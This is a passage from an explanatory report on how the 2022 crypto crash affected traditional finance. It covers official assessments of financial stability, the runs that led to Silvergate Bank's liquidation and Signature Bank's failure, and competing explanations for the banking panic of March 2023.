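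However, Benigno and Rosa (2023), published by the New York Fed and cited by Cornelli and colleagues, found that bitcoin's price doesn't react to economic or interest rate news. If that is right, crypto and shares did not simply fall together each time a central bank made an announcement. Investors could still have gradually lost their appetite for risk in both markets, but this is harder to show than a reaction to a dated announcement. The stronger evidence against crypto having caused the fall in shares is the timing, and how shares moved when FTX failed.

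Forced sales by crypto firms might still have pushed down some prices, and stablecoins offer a rough check on this. According to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2022), the total value of stablecoins had fallen 22 per cent from its April peak to $143 billion, a drop of about $40 billion. TerraUSD accounted for almost half of the drop. Other issuers presumably paid most of the remaining $20 billion or so back to holders. They could have raised the dollars by drawing on bank deposits, waiting for short-term debt to fall due or selling it. The Federal Reserve reported no notable effects on traditional finance. But these redemptions were small compared with the roughly $510 billion held by US prime money market funds alone, and they were spread over about half a year. A run that forced a large stablecoin issuer to sell its assets in two days would have tested markets much more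 severely.

### What the official bodies had measured

By the time Cornelli and colleagues published their results in February 2023, the main official bodies had already reached similar verdicts, some of them before the worst of the crisis. In February 2022, the Financial Stability Board judged that links were limited though growing rapidly. None of the large failures had happened yet, so this was a forecast of what a crash would do. In May, after prices had fallen, the ECB concluded that investors had absorbed a €1.3 trillion drop in crypto values without any risk to financial stability, as reported in City A.M.'s *Crypto crash could threaten global financial stability, ECB warns*.

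Few officials changed their view after the failures of early summer. In July the Bank of England found no immediate effect on British financial stability from Terra's collapse or the trouble at Celsius, according to the news site BeInCrypto. The IMF wrote that month that spillovers had been limited so far. Federal Reserve economists Azar, Baughman and colleagues (2022) agreed in August in *The Financial Stability Implications of Digital Assets*, but described crypto itself as highly fragile. The Financial Stability Board sounded more worried in July, when it wrote that crypto had increasing links with traditional finance and could affect short-term funding markets.

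The Federal Reserve's report came out on 4 November, two days before the run on FTX began. It included a survey of 26 people from banks, investment funds, universities and similar organisations about the greatest risks to US financial stability. Crypto ranked eleventh, down from joint seventh in the spring, according to Kitco News' *Cryptocurrencies, stablecoins no longer among top-10 financial risks* (2022). Respondents were far more worried about inflation, higher interest rates and the war in Ukraine.

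FTX's bankruptcy did not change the official view either. Luis de Guindos, the ECB's vice-president, told reporters there had been no effect on broader financial markets so far, but he also spoke of "obscure channels" between crypto and the rest of finance, according to The Business Post's *Crypto turmoil not a surprise says ECB*. In December the Financial Stability Board (2022) described the risks to date as limited. A week later the Bank of England concluded that neither the fall in crypto prices nor FTX's collapse had posed a material risk to broader financial stability.

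The word "material" sets a high bar. In September 2022, British pension funds nearly caused a breakdown in the market for government bonds. Many had invested through funds that used borrowed money, and when bond prices fell, lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold bonds to raise it, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands, until the Bank of England began buying bonds. Crypto caused nothing like this in 2022. The official verdicts mean that the financial system kept working, though particular people and firms may still have lost heavily.

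Some of these verdicts did not rest on measurement. The authorities could see token prices, the size of the crypto market, and the calm in most of the crypto-linked financial markets they followed, but they had much less information about the links themselves. The Financial Stability Board said the damage had not spread because there were few links, but in the same report it called the available crypto data incomplete, inconsistent and potentially unreliable. In December, the Bank of England supported its view that crypto was small and poorly connected by citing its own *Financial Stability in Focus* from March 2022, before Terra fell. The reasoning was partly circular, because officials explained the lack of visible damage by the lack of links, and the lack of visible damage was among their better reasons to believe that there were few links.

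Crypto's small size was not much reassurance either. In May 2022 the ECB noted that crypto was about as large as the market in repackaged subprime mortgages that had triggered the crisis of 2007–08. Those mortgages were so dangerous because of who held them and how much the holders had borrowed to do so. The agreement among so many bodies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their assessments were not independent. The Financial Stability Board is made up of national authorities and international bodies, so its view partly repeats theirs, and nearly all of them had the same gaps in their data.

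Almost all of these bodies warned that closer links between crypto and ordinary finance would increase the damage. The ECB expected crypto to become a risk to financial stability if it kept growing and tightening its ties with banks. The Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board gave similar warnings after FTX failed, and Cornelli and colleagues wrote that the effects of a crypto shock "could have been much larger" if crypto had been more intertwined with the real economy. The Federal Reserve named runs on stablecoins as the most prominent danger, especially for coins backed by the kinds of short-term debt that money market funds hold.

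These warnings were mostly about links that might grow, but a few American banks already depended heavily on deposits from crypto firms. Such dependence can cause one bank to fail while having a negligible effect on the banking system as a whole. The country test did not measure bank funding, and even the complete loss of a bank as small as Silvergate would barely move a national share index.

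## How did the collapse of FTX bring down Silvergate Bank?

Until 2013 Silvergate was a small Californian bank that lent mainly against real estate. Then its chief executive, Alan Lane, learned that crypto companies were struggling to find banks, and he set out to attract their dollar deposits. Crypto customers' deposits grew from about $770 million in 2017 to $14.1 billion in 2021, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2024) in its lawsuit against Silvergate's parent company and three executives. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Review of the Supervision of Silvergate Bank* (2023) reports that the bank's total assets grew from under $1 billion in 2017 to over $16 billion by the end of 2021.

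The main attraction was the Silvergate Exchange Network, which the bank launched in 2017. Crypto trades around the clock, but ordinary bank wires move only during banking hours. A trader who wants to buy $10 million of bitcoin on a Saturday night may have to wait until Monday to get the dollars to an exchange, and by then the price may have moved by 5 per cent. If the trader and the exchange both had accounts at Silvergate, the bank could lower one balance and raise the other almost instantly. Each new member made the network more useful to the rest, and many of the largest exchanges and investors joined. Members moved $787 billion across it in 2021.

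Customers had to keep dollars at Silvergate to use the network, and they accepted no interest on them. The bank made its money by investing these interest-free deposits. In the third quarter of 2022, Silvergate earned about $91 million in interest on its bonds, loans and cash, and only $8 million in fees from crypto customers.

Silvergate lent very little to crypto firms. Its loans secured by bitcoin came to $302 million at the end of September 2022, or 2 per cent of its assets, and they caused no losses that year. But crypto customers supplied 90 per cent of its deposits, and Kelly and Rose calculate that 89 per cent of all its deposits were uninsured.

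### Who withdrew, and how much

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and Silvergate lost about half of its deposits within days. The bank's balance sheets, in billions of dollars, show the damage by the end of the year:

| | 31 December 2021 | 30 September 2022 | 31 December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 5.4 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Bonds | 8.6 | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| Loans | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Other assets | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
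| **Total assets** | **16.0** | **15.5** | **11.4** |
| Crypto customers' deposits | 14.1 | 11.9 | 3.8 |
| Other deposits | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Short-term borrowing | 0 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Other liabilities | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shareholders' capital | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Silvergate's crypto deposits fell by 68 per cent in the fourth quarter, but its total deposits fell by 52 per cent because it replaced some of the lost money with brokered certificates of deposit. These are fixed-term deposits that a bank obtains through brokers by paying market interest rates.

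FTX's own money explains little of the outflow. FTX and its affiliates had held nearly $1 billion at the bank, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's page *Silvergate Bank*. Even if they withdrew all of it, other crypto customers must have taken out about $7 billion. Exchanges cut their deposits by 62 per cent and institutional investors cut theirs by 82 per cent. Few closed their accounts, though. Silvergate had 1,620 crypto customers at the end of December, 57 fewer than in September, and traffic on the network rose by 4 per cent over the quarter. Customers were still using the network to move dollars, but they kept much less money at the bank.

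Silvergate's customers had two likely reasons to withdraw their deposits. The first is that when an exchange's own customers cash out, it has to send dollars to their banks, whatever it thinks of Silvergate. Silvergate's *Form 8-K* (2023), which includes a transcript of its January call with investors, attributes the outflow to a crisis of confidence across the industry that led customers to take less risk. The second is that some customers may have worried about Silvergate itself. Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2022 three US senators asked the bank about reports that it had helped to move FTX customers' money to Alameda. The deposit figures don't show how much of the outflow came from each reason.

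### How withdrawals turned into losses

Silvergate first borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco and later sold bonds. The San Francisco bank is one of a group of regional lenders that Congress created to support mortgage lending, and it lends to member banks against collateral. At the end of 2022, Silvergate owed it $4.3 billion.

Borrowing gave Silvergate time but made its business model unprofitable. In the fourth quarter, its taxable bonds yielded 2.64 per cent, while its short-term borrowing cost 3.94 per cent. At those rates, $1 billion of bonds earned about $26 million a year if funded by interest-free deposits but lost $13 million a year if funded by borrowing. The bank could afford this for a few months if its customers came back, but they did not return.

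A simplified example shows what happened when Silvergate had to sell bonds. A bank has 15 in cash, 75 in bonds and 10 in loans, funded by 90 of deposits and 10 of shareholders' capital. Interest rates have risen, so the bonds would now sell for 8 per cent less than 75. The bank may still keep them at 75 in its accounts (their "book value") as long as it classes them as "held to maturity", meaning it intends to keep them until they pay out in full.

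Half of the deposits, 45, now leave. Cash covers 15, so the bank must raise 30 by selling bonds. Since each unit of book value brings in only 0.92, it has to sell bonds with a book value of 32.6:

30 / 0.92 = 32.6, so the loss is 32.6 − 30 = 2.6

Capital falls from 10 to 7.4. But the sale casts doubt on the bank's stated intention to keep the rest of its bonds. If it must now value all its bonds at market prices, its total loss is 8 per cent of the original 75, or 6, and capital falls to 4. The bank then has 39 in bonds and 10 in loans against 45 in deposits. It can still repay all its depositors, but it has lost 60 per cent of its capital even though none of its loans went bad.

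Silvergate went through the same steps. In the fourth quarter it sold $5.2 billion of bonds at a loss of $751 million, including some it had classed as held to maturity. It reclassified the remaining held-to-maturity bonds so that they appeared at market value. It also booked a $135 million loss on another $1.7 billion of bonds it expected to sell soon, and wrote off $196 million of payment technology. Its net loss for the quarter was $1.05 billion. Capital fell by only about $0.7 billion, partly because Silvergate had already deducted paper losses on the bonds it had classed as available for sale.

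Two of the ratios US regulators use to judge a bank's capital gave very different results for Silvergate. The first divides capital by assets weighted for risk. Silvergate's was 54 per cent, far above the 8 per cent needed to qualify as "well capitalised", the regulators' top grade. The second, the leverage ratio, divides capital by average total assets without weighting them. It fell from 10.45 to 5.12 per cent in three months, just above the 5 per cent needed for the same grade. With about $15 billion of average assets, the bank had roughly $18 million more capital than that threshold required.

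The same run would have cost Silvergate much less a year earlier. At the end of 2021 it had $5.4 billion in cash and had deducted only $7 million of paper losses from its capital. In the next three months, as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, Silvergate's cash fell by $4 billion and its bond holdings rose by $3.6 billion. By September the deducted losses had grown to $520 million. FTX's failure set off the withdrawals, but rising rates and the bank's own bond purchases made them expensive. Other banks had paper losses too. Kelly and Rose estimate that Silvergate's further losses, not yet deducted, equalled 32 per cent of its capital, about half the industry average. Other banks could wait for their bonds to mature because their depositors stayed.

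### Why the cash on hand did not reassure customers

On 17 January 2023 Lane told investors that Silvergate held more cash than it owed its crypto customers. At the end of December it had $4.6 billion of cash against $3.8 billion of their deposits. But most of the cash was borrowed from the Home Loan Bank, as National Mortgage News' *Silvergate Bank loaded up on $4.3 billion in Home Loan bank advances* reported. If every crypto customer had withdrawn, Silvergate would have had less than $1 billion in cash left to repay the $4.3 billion loan, and would have had to sell more bonds.

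The SEC alleges that the finance chief, Antonio Martino, knew this. According to its complaint, the loans fell due in January and February, and Silvergate could repay them only by selling billions of dollars of bonds. Yet the company announced that it expected to sell only $1.7 billion in the first quarter, including $1.5 billion already sold. It then sold another $1 billion. Silvergate settled without admitting or denying the charges, and Martino denied them, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Silvergate Capital Corporation, former execs with misleading investors*.

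American Banker's *Silvergate has 'fully repaid' Home Loan Bank advances* reported that Silvergate had repaid the Home Loan Bank in full by the beginning of March. Some people in crypto suspected that the lender had demanded its money early, causing the final run. The lender told CoinDesk (2023) that it had not requested or forced early repayment, and that Silvergate had made the decision alone. Even without such a demand, Silvergate had to repay the loan soon, and selling bonds to do so used up more of its capital.

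On 1 March the parent company announced that its annual report would be late. In the notice, quoted by TipRanks, it warned that losses on the latest bond sales could leave the bank less than well capitalised. It was also assessing whether it could stay in business for another year. Customers withdrew large sums again. On 3 March Silvergate announced the closure of its exchange network, which had been the main reason to hold dollars there. The bank's directors voted to liquidate the bank on 7 March, according to the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2023). The next day, Silvergate (2023) announced that it would wind down the bank and repay all deposits.

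### Did regulators force the closure?

Silvergate's parent company later blamed regulators for the bank's collapse. When it filed for bankruptcy in September 2024, its chief administrative officer, Elaine Hetrick, declared under oath that the bank had survived the run and paid depositors as they withdrew. American Banker's *Silvergate executive blames Fed, FDIC and OCC for bank's collapse* reports that she faulted the three federal bank regulators instead. According to Banking Dive, they had issued a joint statement in early 2023 expressing "significant safety and soundness concerns" about banks whose business was concentrated in crypto. Hetrick argued that this change of approach made Silvergate's business untenable.

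A rough calculation gives her argument some support. In the fourth quarter Silvergate earned 3.88 per cent a year on cash it kept at other banks. At that rate, the remaining $3.8 billion of interest-free crypto deposits would have brought in about $149 million a year. Running costs, excluding one-off charges, were about $154 million a year, and the company expected to save roughly $30 million of that by dismissing 200 employees, 40 per cent of its staff. A much smaller Silvergate might therefore have made a modest profit, if regulators had allowed it to continue and the remaining customers had stayed.

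But customers left again in March, and each $1 billion of lost deposits would have reduced yearly income by about $39 million. The joint statement also came after the bank had lost most of its crypto deposits and more than half of its capital. The SEC gives other reasons for the liquidation, including the auditor's demand that the company correct its accounts for expected bond losses and the cost of repairing its controls against money laundering. The bank had allegedly failed to properly monitor about $1 trillion of transactions on its network and had missed nearly $9 billion of suspicious transfers by FTX and related firms. FTX therefore damaged Silvergate both by frightening its customers and by exposing it to legal action over FTX's transfers.

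Hetrick was defending the managers of a bankrupt company, so her account calls for some caution. Regulatory pressure probably did make it harder for Silvergate to recover. Even so, a bank that depended on one industry for nine tenths of its deposits had little else to rely on when that industry withdrew its money. Kelly and Rose similarly argue that customers kept leaving during the run, even though the bank could repay them, because they doubted it had a future.

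### What the supervisors treated as ordinary banking

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the state of California supervised Silvergate. Under a federal rule called Regulation H, a state-chartered bank in the Federal Reserve system needs the Federal Reserve Board's approval before changing the general character of its business. The inspector general found that the Board and the San Francisco Fed had considered requiring Silvergate to apply but decided against it. Both regarded taking dollar deposits and lending to crypto customers as traditional banking.

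This reading of the rule covered Silvergate's activities but not the customers it served. Deposits from crypto exchanges look the same in the accounts as deposits from other businesses, but a token crash can lead many exchanges to withdraw their money in the same week. The inspector general concluded that the narrow reading appeared to contradict the Board's guidance, which called for an assessment of the risks in a bank's change of strategy. Under this reading, Silvergate could gradually turn from a mortgage and commercial lender into a bank for a single industry, without approval or any special conditions.

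The review also concluded that examiners should have acted earlier and more forcefully on the bank's unchecked growth, volatile funding and weak controls, though some interviewees said a lack of resources had held the examiners back. The examiners had guidance on depositors who leave for a better interest rate, but not on uninsured deposits that earn no interest, deposits concentrated in one industry, or banks that were growing very fast. Silvergate passed $10 billion of assets in 2021 but did not move to the examination group for larger banks until January 2022.

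The inspector general also put some of the blame on Silvergate's board and senior management, calling them ineffective. It found that family relationships among the bank's leaders had undermined its risk management.

The inspector general was judging with hindsight. Only a summary of the review was published, because Silvergate was still open and the full report contained confidential information. The summary doesn't show that an application would have saved the bank. The Board might have approved the new business with weak conditions, or with a limit on crypto deposits that Silvergate would have had to obey during the boom. But someone reviewing an application would have had to ask, years before the run, what would happen if these customers all left together. The Board accepted all twelve of the review's recommendations, including better guidance on concentrated and uninsured deposits.

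### Who bore the loss

Silvergate had returned all its depositors' money by November 2023, according to Blockworks' *Silvergate’s shuttering caused by ‘intense regulatory pressure’*, and the Federal Reserve (2024) confirmed the following July that the liquidation was complete. The government's deposit insurance fund paid nothing. FedFin (2023), a consultancy, noted in January 2023 that the Home Loan Bank's claim on Silvergate's assets ranked ahead even of the FDIC's. If Silvergate had failed that month with the loan outstanding, the Home Loan Bank would have been repaid first, and any shortfall would have fallen on uninsured depositors and the insurance fund.

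Silvergate's shareholders lost the most. The bank's parent company had once been worth billions of dollars on the stock market, but its value fell to just over $155 million by the close of trading on 8 March 2023, according to Crowdfund Insider's *The End. Silvergate Decides to Liquidate Silvergate Bank*. When the parent company went bankrupt in 2024, it had about $163 million in cash and expected to repay bondholders the full $18 million it owed them, according to CryptoSlate.

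Depositors were safe because the bonds were sound and the shareholders' capital was large enough to cover the losses. In the simplified bank, shareholders had supplied 10 and the fall in bond prices cost 6. If shareholders had supplied only 5 and depositors 95, the same fall would have left the bank owing 1 more than it owned, and someone other than the shareholders would have had to pay the difference.

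## Did crypto cause Signature Bank's failure and the panic of March 2023?

Signature Bank was ten times the size of Silvergate and depended on crypto far less. It opened in New York in 2001, took large deposits from mid-sized companies and lent mainly against commercial property. In 2018 it set up a group to collect deposits from crypto firms. In January 2019 it launched Signet, a payment network that, like Silvergate's, let customers send each other dollars at any hour. Around the same time it opened an office in San Francisco and began seeking business from private equity and venture capital firms, so crypto was only one of several new businesses.

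The FDIC (2023), which was Signature's main federal supervisor as well as its deposit insurer, published a review of the failure seven weeks afterwards. The year-end figures, in billions of dollars, show how quickly the crypto money came and went:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto firms' deposits | 1.7 | 9.0 | 28.7 | 17.8 |
| All deposits | 40.4 | 63.3 | 106.2 | 88.6 |
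| Crypto share of deposits | 4% | 14% | 27% | 20% |
| Cash | 0.9 | 12.4 | 29.8 | 6.1 |
| Loans | 39.4 | 49.2 | 65.2 | 74.9 |

Crypto firms accounted for 62 per cent of the $17.6 billion in deposits that Signature lost in 2022, mostly in the last quarter. Some of this was deliberate, because the bank had decided to rely less on crypto. Kelly and Rose suspect it did so because investors had turned against banks with crypto customers. Signature's share price had been falling with each crypto failure.

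Signature was careful with its crypto deposits at first. Between 2019 and 2021 they grew by $27 billion and its cash grew by almost $29 billion, so at the end of 2021 it could have repaid every crypto customer in cash. In 2022, while deposits were leaving, it added almost $10 billion of loans and $4 billion of investments, and borrowed part of the money it needed. If it had left its loans and investments alone and borrowed nothing more, it would have ended the year with about $12 billion in cash, twice what it had.

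### Two tests of a bank's dependence on crypto

A bank can fail because it loses money on crypto or because crypto firms take their money out, and each danger needs its own test. For direct exposure, the test is whether losses on crypto firms and tokens would exceed the bank's capital:

exposure × loss rate > capital

Kelly and Rose's figures imply that Signature had roughly $8 billion of capital. Losing 80 cents on every dollar lent to crypto firms would have wiped that out only if the bank had lent them at least $10 billion. The FDIC's review mentions some lending to the industry but nothing on that scale. Most of the growth in Signature's loans came from short-term credit to private equity funds. FTX and its affiliates had no loans from the bank, only deposits, which Signature put at 0.1 per cent of its total deposits, or roughly $100 million.

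For funding dependence, the test is whether customers could withdraw more than the bank can pay out:

withdrawals > cash + what the bank can borrow that day

At the end of 2022 Signature had $6.1 billion in cash and $17.8 billion in deposits from crypto firms. If those firms had withdrawn 34 per cent of their deposits, Signature would have used up all its cash before borrowing anything. Withdrawals on that scale were plausible, because Signature's crypto deposits had fallen by 38 per cent over the previous year and Silvergate's by 68 per cent in a single quarter.

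Signature's survival would then have depended on how much it could borrow. Besides cash, it held about $24 billion of US Treasury and government agency bonds, which are normally easy to borrow against. The cash and bonds together equalled 34 per cent of all deposits, while 90 per cent of deposits were uninsured. But the bonds could help only if a lender accepted them before the day's payments were due, and Signature had never properly prepared for that.

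### From Wednesday to Sunday

Signature was already under suspicion when the panic began. The press often mentioned it together with Silvergate, and Silvergate's announcement on 1 March that it would publish its accounts late had raised new questions about Signature's cash.

On Wednesday 8 March, at 4:06 p.m. New York time, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it was losing deposits faster than it had forecast. Venture capital investors had cut back in 2022, and SVB's start-up customers were spending their deposits. The bank had lost $25 billion of deposits in the last three quarters of 2022 and another $10 billion since. It had sold $24 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and now wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors, but it had only a conditional promise of $500 million. Silvergate announced at 4:30 p.m. that it was closing.

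On Thursday SVB's customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected requests for more than $100 billion the next day. The two together would have been about 86 per cent of its deposits. Also on Thursday, a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, accused Signature of helping FTX and Silvergate to launder money through Signet. News outlets reported the accusation more widely on Friday.

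Regulators closed SVB at 11:39 a.m. New York time on Friday 10 March, and the FDIC announced that uninsured depositors would not immediately get all their money back. At noon, Signature's president was still rejecting examiners' concerns about his bank's uninsured deposits. The run on Signature started that afternoon. Customers asked for $18.6 billion, 20 per cent of the bank's deposits, in about 1,600 withdrawals that averaged $11.6 million.

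If Signature still had the cash it held at the end of December, it needed to borrow at least $12.5 billion within a few hours. The bank struggled to work out how much it needed. It approached the Federal Home Loan Bank of New York too late in the day to draw on its credit line there. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, the discount window, lends only against collateral, and Signature had not pledged enough to cover the payments. Some of its assets could not simply secure a second loan because they were already pledged to the Home Loan Bank, which had the right to sell them if Signature failed to pay. The Home Loan Bank agreed to let the New York Fed's claim rank ahead of its own, and Signature got its loan just before the Federal Reserve's payment system closed for the day.

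Signature had also counted on borrowing against its loans to private equity funds. These funds draw on a credit line to buy a company and repay it when their investors send the money they promised. The New York Fed would not accept the loans as collateral because many of the funds had foreign investors. Signature had spent months trying to persuade the Fed to accept them and had hired two law firms to make the case. It tried again that weekend, without success, and was still counting the loans as potential collateral hours before it closed.

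By Sunday afternoon, customers had asked to withdraw up to $7.9 billion on Monday morning. The FDIC calculated that Signature could raise at most $3 billion. The second test applied again here, and Signature fell $4.9 billion short. New York State's Department of Financial Services, which had licensed the bank, closed it on Sunday evening.

### Who withdrew their money?

In *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, a staff study that the FDIC (2026) released in May, Karyen Chu and nine colleagues used data from the deposit and wire systems of Signature, SVB and First Republic to follow individual transactions day by day in the weeks around each bank's failure. Depositors with large uninsured balances were far more likely to run than others, and retail customers whose money was fully insured generally stayed until the bank failed.

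A few very large customers dominated the runs. At Signature, the largest 0.5 per cent of depositors held 62 per cent of the money, according to American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*. *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, veridelisi's summary of the underlying study, gives equivalent shares of 39 per cent at SVB and 50 per cent at First Republic. Banking Dive reports that 65 per cent of these top depositors ran at Signature, and 74 per cent at each of the other two banks. Those who ran typically withdrew nearly everything, including money in accounts they may have needed for daily business. If those who ran at Signature had average balances for their group, they withdrew about 40 per cent of the bank's deposits, most of the roughly 50 per cent it lost in all.

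The study puts the uninsured share of Signature's deposits at 76 per cent, while the FDIC's 2023 review, which draws on the bank's regulatory filings, puts it at 90 per cent. On deposits of $88.6 billion, the difference is about $12 billion. The most likely reason for it is "pass-through" insurance, which covers each of the people for whom a firm holds money. If a payroll company holds $30 million in one account for 10,000 workers who are owed $3,000 each, all of it is insured, because each worker's share is below the $250,000 limit. A bank that looks only at account sizes would count almost all of it as uninsured.

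Pass-through insurance is probably not the only difference between the two methods. For SVB, the study's 94 per cent matches what the bank reported. For First Republic, its 74 per cent is higher than the 67 per cent that Kelly and Rose took from the bank's filings, and pass-through insurance could only have lowered the study's figure. American Banker's *The FDIC should release more data on deposit behavior during bank runs* calls on the agency to publish all the underlying data, which would let outsiders check such differences.

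The study found that some types of large depositors ran like the others even though they had pass-through coverage. The firm that controls the account decides whether to move the money, and a payroll company cannot risk having its bank shut on payday, even if the workers would eventually get their money back.

New York's review of Signature's failure, which Kelly and Rose quote, found that crypto customers' share of the withdrawals on 10 March was roughly in line with their share of deposits. They held about 18 per cent of deposits by then, so they must have asked for around $3.3 billion of the $18.6 billion. The bank could have paid that amount alone from its cash that day, but its other customers asked for about $15 billion, far more than its year-end cash.

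Crypto withdrawals are therefore a poor explanation for Friday's run, but earlier ones had weakened the bank. Crypto firms took out $10.9 billion in 2022, which would have covered more than half of Friday's withdrawals if Signature had still held it in cash.

Crypto may also have hurt Signature by damaging the bank's reputation. New York's review concluded that the bigger problem was having so many uninsured deposits while being seen as a "crypto bank". Paul Tierno, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, also cited the perceived risk of crypto as a reason for withdrawals, according to Blockworks' *US Congressional Research Finds Perception of Crypto Risk Spurred Bank Withdrawals*.

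But Signature's customers also had a reason to leave that was unrelated to crypto. A bank with many uninsured deposits had failed that morning, and its depositors could not access all of their money. Withdrawal records show who left and when, but not which of the two worries made them leave.

### Bond losses or business models?

Most accounts of March 2023 start with banks' losses on bonds. Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende, economists at the Federal Reserve, describe how the rapid rise in interest rates left banks with large paper losses on bonds and loans. Withdrawals at SVB turned some of these into real losses. On this view, the banks in most danger had both large paper losses and many uninsured deposits.

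Kelly and Rose argue that these two measures pick out the wrong banks. They compare the six banks that came under the most pressure with the industry average, using figures from the end of 2022, except that Silvergate's losses are from September. The losses in the table are ones the banks had not yet deducted from their capital.

| Bank | Uninsured share of deposits | Paper losses as a share of capital | Outcome |
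|---|---|---|---|
| Silvergate | 89% | 32% | Closed itself |
| SVB | 94% | 87% | Failed |
| Signature | 89% | 27% | Failed |
| First Republic | 67% | 154% | Failed |
| PacWest | 50% | 49% | Survived through a merger |
| Western Alliance | 54% | 75% | Survived |
| Industry average | about 45% | about 65% | |

The usual account fits SVB well. It also fits First Republic, whose paper losses exceeded its capital. Signature had plenty of uninsured deposits, but its paper losses were less than half the average, so bond losses cannot explain why it was the next bank to fail after SVB.

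Many banks with worse figures had no run. In September 2022, 722 American banks had paper losses of more than half their core capital on bonds they planned to hold to maturity. Amalgamated Bank, which mostly served trade unions and charities, later had paper losses equal to all its capital, and 62 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. Its deposits still grew in the quarter when the Wall Street Journal reported this.

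Payment records also show that balance sheets only partly explain which banks suffered runs in March 2023. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses data on payments between banks to identify 22 that did. It finds that weak balance sheets made a run more likely, but that many equally weak banks escaped. Nine of the 22 were not among the worst tenth of banks on any of four measures (cash, capital, uninsured deposits and bond losses). The 22 were also more likely than other banks to have publicly traded shares, and every depositor can see a share price fall at the same time. Cipriani and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that coordination mattered, meaning that depositors ran where they expected others to run.

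*Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that New York Fed researchers examined more than 3,000 past runs and found that weak finances, more than panic alone, determined which ones ended in failure. This does not contradict the evidence on coordination. That evidence is about which banks suffer runs, rather than which of them survive. The finding also leaves open what counts as weakness. Signature's bonds were in better shape than most, but it had little cash and no tested plan to borrow.

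Kelly and Rose think instead that the banks in most trouble had built their business around crypto or venture capital, two industries that grew fast when interest rates were low and shrank when rates rose. These banks' customers drew down deposits for months before the panic. Then, within half an hour on 8 March, Silvergate announced its closure and SVB revealed how quickly its customers were spending. Depositors learned that this business model might have no future, and they left other banks that seemed to have the same one.

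This explains some things that balance sheets cannot. Signature and Silvergate were the two American banks best known for serving crypto firms, which is a good reason why Signature came next. Five of the six banks in the table had their headquarters in the western United States, and four of those served start-ups, their investors or people who worked with them. This also helps explain why government protection did not end the runs. Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank* reports that money kept leaving after regulators guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature. Signature lost a fifth of its deposits on Friday and about half by the following Friday, so it appears to have lost more money after the guarantee than before. A company whose deposits are guaranteed may still want a bank that will be able to lend to it next year.

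Share prices offer some independent support for Kelly and Rose's grouping of these banks. Of the 74 banks in two leading share indices, Signature, SVB and PacWest had the three largest falls in the year before March 2023, and First Republic had the fifth largest. Investors had evidently singled out these banks before the panic, so the grouping isn't based only on the fact that they failed.

Kelly and Rose treat the perceived weakness of a bank's business model as the missing factor in Cipriani and colleagues' results. This explanation is harder to test than the one it is meant to replace. A regulator can rank every American bank by uninsured deposits, but no comparable list ranks them by how doubtful their business models look. Without such a measure, almost any unexplained run could count as support. Signature fits if its customers saw it as a crypto bank, but four fifths of its deposits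 came from outside crypto, and it lent mainly to property owners and private equity funds. First Republic fits only indirectly, through customers who worked in or around the technology industry, and its paper losses explain its trouble at least as well.

The most convincing explanation combines uninsured deposits with links to crypto and venture capital. Uninsured deposits determined how much money could leave, and those links help explain which banks depositors thought of first. Bond losses gave depositors at SVB and First Republic a sound financial reason to worry. That reason was much weaker at Signature, where the bank's reputation and lack of ready cash mattered more.

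### Was poor management the root cause?

The FDIC's review attributes Signature's collapse to contagion from Silvergate and SVB, but names poor management as the "root cause". Signature grew by 134 per cent from 2019 to 2021, while similar banks grew by 33 per cent. In 2021 it breached its own 10 per cent limit on the growth of crypto deposits, and responded by raising the limit to 35 per cent of total assets. About 60 customers held 40 per cent of its deposits, yet it never properly tested how fast such customers might leave. When examiners showed its managers a paper on the 2008 runs at Washington Mutual and IndyMac, the managers replied that Signature was different.

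This largely explains why Signature could not meet its withdrawals. A bank that had pledged its bonds to the Federal Reserve in advance, and practised borrowing against them, would have been much more likely to survive the weekend. But the managers' mistakes explain little about why customers ran on that particular Friday. The managers had been making the same mistakes for years, and most customers knew nothing about Signature's borrowing plans.

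The FDIC was also judging a bank it had supervised. Its examiners had marked down Signature's handling of cash and funding in 2019, but they rated its management satisfactory until 11 March 2023, the day before it closed. The FDIC admits in its review that a downgrade would have been sensible by the second half of 2021. It also reports that about 40 per cent of its posts for examining large banks in the New York region had been vacant or temporarily filled since 2020. Signature did not receive the examination report for 2021 until December 2022, after most of the cash had gone.

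Supervisors' warnings were a poor predictor of which banks would fail. SVB had 31 open warnings when it collapsed, according to Kelly and Rose, while First Republic had none. Bad management made Signature more vulnerable, but it alone cannot explain a panic that hit several banks in the same few days.

### How far was crypto responsible for the wider panic?

Crypto did not cause the losses that ruined SVB, the largest bank to fail that March. SVB lost money on bonds, and its start-up customers had been drawing down their deposits for nearly a year. Customers had reason enough to leave once they knew that the bank had sold all the bonds it could readily sell and still lacked new capital.

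Silvergate may have made SVB's depositors leave faster. SVB's chief executive, Gregory Becker, told Congress that the press had linked the two banks because Silvergate had lost money selling bonds to repay its depositors. A Financial Times article in February 2023 had described Silvergate as SVB's "smaller rival". Kelly and Rose think Silvergate's closure probably made the run worse. Boldrini and Carletti, in *Crisis Preparedness in the Era of Digital Banking*, also believe exposure to crypto intensified SVB's outflows.

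None of this shows how many depositors would have stayed if Silvergate had closed a week later. Becker also had reason to blame events outside his bank. SVB's ten largest depositors had $13.3 billion there, and a few venture capital firms could warn hundreds of start-ups within hours. The news about Silvergate probably added to the alarm, but SVB would very likely have failed without it.

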